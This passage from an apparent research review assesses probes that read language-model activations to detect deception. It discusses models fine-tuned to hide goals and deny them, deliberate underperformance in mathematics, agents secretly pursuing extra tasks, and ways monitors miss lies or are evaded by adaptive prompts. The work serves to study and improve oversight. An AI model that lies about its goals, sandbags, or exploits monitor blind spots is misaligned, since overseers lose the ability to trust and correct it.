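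$$\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big]$$

of cases. With rates of 5% and 90%, they agree 92.5% of the time. In one control, Jayabahu gave a model both kinds of instruction but inserted responses that stated no value at all, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still separated the two instructions.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the original probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on harmless text that resembles deception. Both probes used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct; one was trained on a dataset of paired instructions and the other on role-play scenarios. In the tests, the model wrote sarcastic remarks, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited a given line as an actor in rehearsal. Every response counted as honest because nobody was misled.

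| Harmless task | Responses classed as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting a line | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% with the role-play probe, 4% with the paired-instruction probe |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false content or deception as a topic, not to an intention to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes could detect topics related to deception.

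The results suggest that no single surface sign explains them all. Translated lies contain false content but triggered the probes much less often than recited ones. The rate for the alien may be low simply because its statements are true, since in the published example it correctly names Russia as the largest country. A model playing a peasant who believes in evil spirits makes statements that the model itself has reason to think false, and the two probes disagreed almost completely about these.

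Whether the sarcasm results are errors depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A sarcastic claim that the Mona Lisa is unknown is false, and the model presumably represents it as false, so a probe for knowing falsehoods should respond to it, but a probe for deceptive intent should not. Gupta and colleagues also tested the paired-instruction probe outside its training conditions. It was trained on unfinished factual statements, but they averaged its score over whole responses. They limit their conclusion to these probes and conditions.

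*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes. A baseline deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model playing a company spokesperson, whose instructions allowed it to omit or play down information. A probe trained specifically on overt lies classed the answer as honest. Jayabahu reports that Natarajan and colleagues traced 70.6% of the variation in AUROC among about 2,000 probes to the pair of prompts used for training. What such a probe measures therefore depends heavily on the choice of that pair.

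### Projections meant to isolate deception

If surface wording disturbs a probe, one remedy is to restrict it to directions that represent truth separately from wording. Truth2D, a method from Bürger and colleagues, keeps two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared Truth2D with an ordinary logistic probe and with iterative null-space projection (INLP). They trained the probes on a benchmark's example lies plus 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

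The table gives AUROCs at two layers, one a fifth and the other two thirds of the way through the network. The last column gives a reference score from a probe trained on half of the test dataset, using activations taken after a follow-up question about deception.

| Kind of lie | Logistic | Truth2D | INLP | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity on instruction | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.82 | 1.00, 1.00 |
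| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.61 | 0.41, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers on hazardous topics | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.94, 0.95 |

Truth2D never differs from the logistic probe by more than 0.05 in either direction, though Moustafa and colleagues describe it as the clearest improvement among the more structured probes. They did not test the differences for statistical significance. The projections did not isolate a signal that carries over to new kinds of lie. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-27B, sparse autoencoder features also gave no consistent gain.

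The high scores in the last column mean that the activations separate honest from dishonest answers within each dataset. But the probes may be detecting differences in wording rather than dishonesty. For example, a model that lies about hazardous knowledge denies knowing something it would admit to knowing if it were honest.

That difference could also explain the scores near 0.14. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the internal representation of these lies is inverted relative to that of ordinary fabrications. But a probe that treats cautious denials as honest and talk of dangerous abilities as suspicious would produce the same scores. As with Jayabahu's game, a score far below chance indicates that the probe detects a consistent signal, but not what that signal is.

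The labels may contribute to the problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found errors in the labels for lies under pressure to cause harm. They also presented evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a model does not believe it has a secret goal, its denial is not a lie, and a probe that classifies the denial as honest is correct.

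### The case for deception probes

The best recent defence of these probes uses much more training data and a narrower target. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, whatever the model's intention. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of honest and false examples, and controls for length and the number of messages. Each falsehood contradicts the preceding text or a well-known fact, so labelling it does not require guessing what a particular model believes.

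Their method also cancels part of any remaining nuisance. After a model has acted, they insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the activations once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and use the difference. If the context adds the same amount to both scores, the subtraction removes that amount. A context that changes how the model represents the two answers can still affect the result.

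On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue an extra task, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. On a second test, the corresponding scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the full dataset was used. These results are impressive for monitoring, but they are weak evidence that a probe detects dishonesty in particular, because a reader of the visible text could do almost as well.

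Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore tested cases in which the text does not reveal whether the model is lying. They used models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. This is the closest to a matched comparison in this literature, and sarcasm, role-play and length cannot explain the result. The probe may, however, be detecting a goal's familiarity to the model trained on it rather than lying.

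The probe's AUROC varied across eight models with other hidden goals. It was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them, 81% and 83% for two that concealed the user's gender, and 63% for one trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the last model did not believe it had the goal in that context. The probe reached 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports this reading. The test left out less clear-cut cases, because it included only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged. A much simpler baseline had about the same median AUROC as the probe (91.3% against 90.8%). It used the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it answered truthfully.

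Much of the improvement probably comes from this dataset being larger and more varied than the 1,000 examples Moustafa and colleagues added. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also used newer models and more complex probes, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the data.

### Long inputs

A probe that works on short text can fail on longer text, even if its target stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts because training on long ones cost more than ten times as much, and existing kinds of probe then performed poorly on long prompts.

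The problem depends on how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. A common choice is the average,

$$f(S) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose 50 tokens of a malicious request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 2, which is clearly positive. If the same request sits inside 10,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.97. A longer prompt has diluted the signal.

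Kramár and colleagues' alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest score over all tokens for each of several learned directions and adds these maxima, so harmless tokens cannot dilute a high score. But the longer the text, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score highly by chance. If one harmless token in 100,000 crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 100 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens 9.5% of the time. Another of their designs requires a high average over ten neighbouring tokens, which should reduce false alarms caused by single tokens.

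The new designs improved results on long prompts, and the work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. For other changes, such as multi-turn conversations, the probes needed varied training data as well as the new designs. None of the methods greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor.

These probes are meant to detect misuse by users, so the results apply to deception probes only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable because a lie can also occupy one sentence of a long answer. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which the honest text around a lie may dilute the signal when a probe averages over the response. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that long agent transcripts caused false positives unless the researchers asked a more specific follow-up question.

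### What this means for monitoring

A confounded monitor can raise false alarms, miss real cases, or both. Suppose a probe responds only to role-play, which appears in 95% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers in its training data. The probe will look accurate on similar test data. But on a creative-writing service where 40% of honest answers and only 10% of lies involve role-play, it will flag 40% of the honest answers and miss 90% of the lies. Erasing the role-play direction might not solve this, because when role-play and lying are correlated in the training data, the edit can also remove part of the signal for lying.

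A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a monitor runs at one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of falsification cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If the same rates applied to a million responses of which 1,000 were deceptive, the first threshold would catch 568 and raise about 20,000 false alarms. The second would catch 189 and raise about 10,000, so a smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

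The same experiment illustrates how well a probe can perform using only surface signs. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe had no access to the Gemini models' internal representations, so it could only detect signs of falsification in the text.

Developers can reduce false alarms by adding a second check. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and send the remaining cases to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error margins were wide. The second check does not help with a lie that lacks the surface sign, because the probe gives the response a low score and it is never sent to the language model. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring responses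 would reveal some of these misses.

Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any deployment of potentially risky models, but warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Anthropic's interpretability team is also investing in monitors that read activations. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors of the visible text less reliable (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Anthropic already uses the team's tools for translating internal activity into text in production monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
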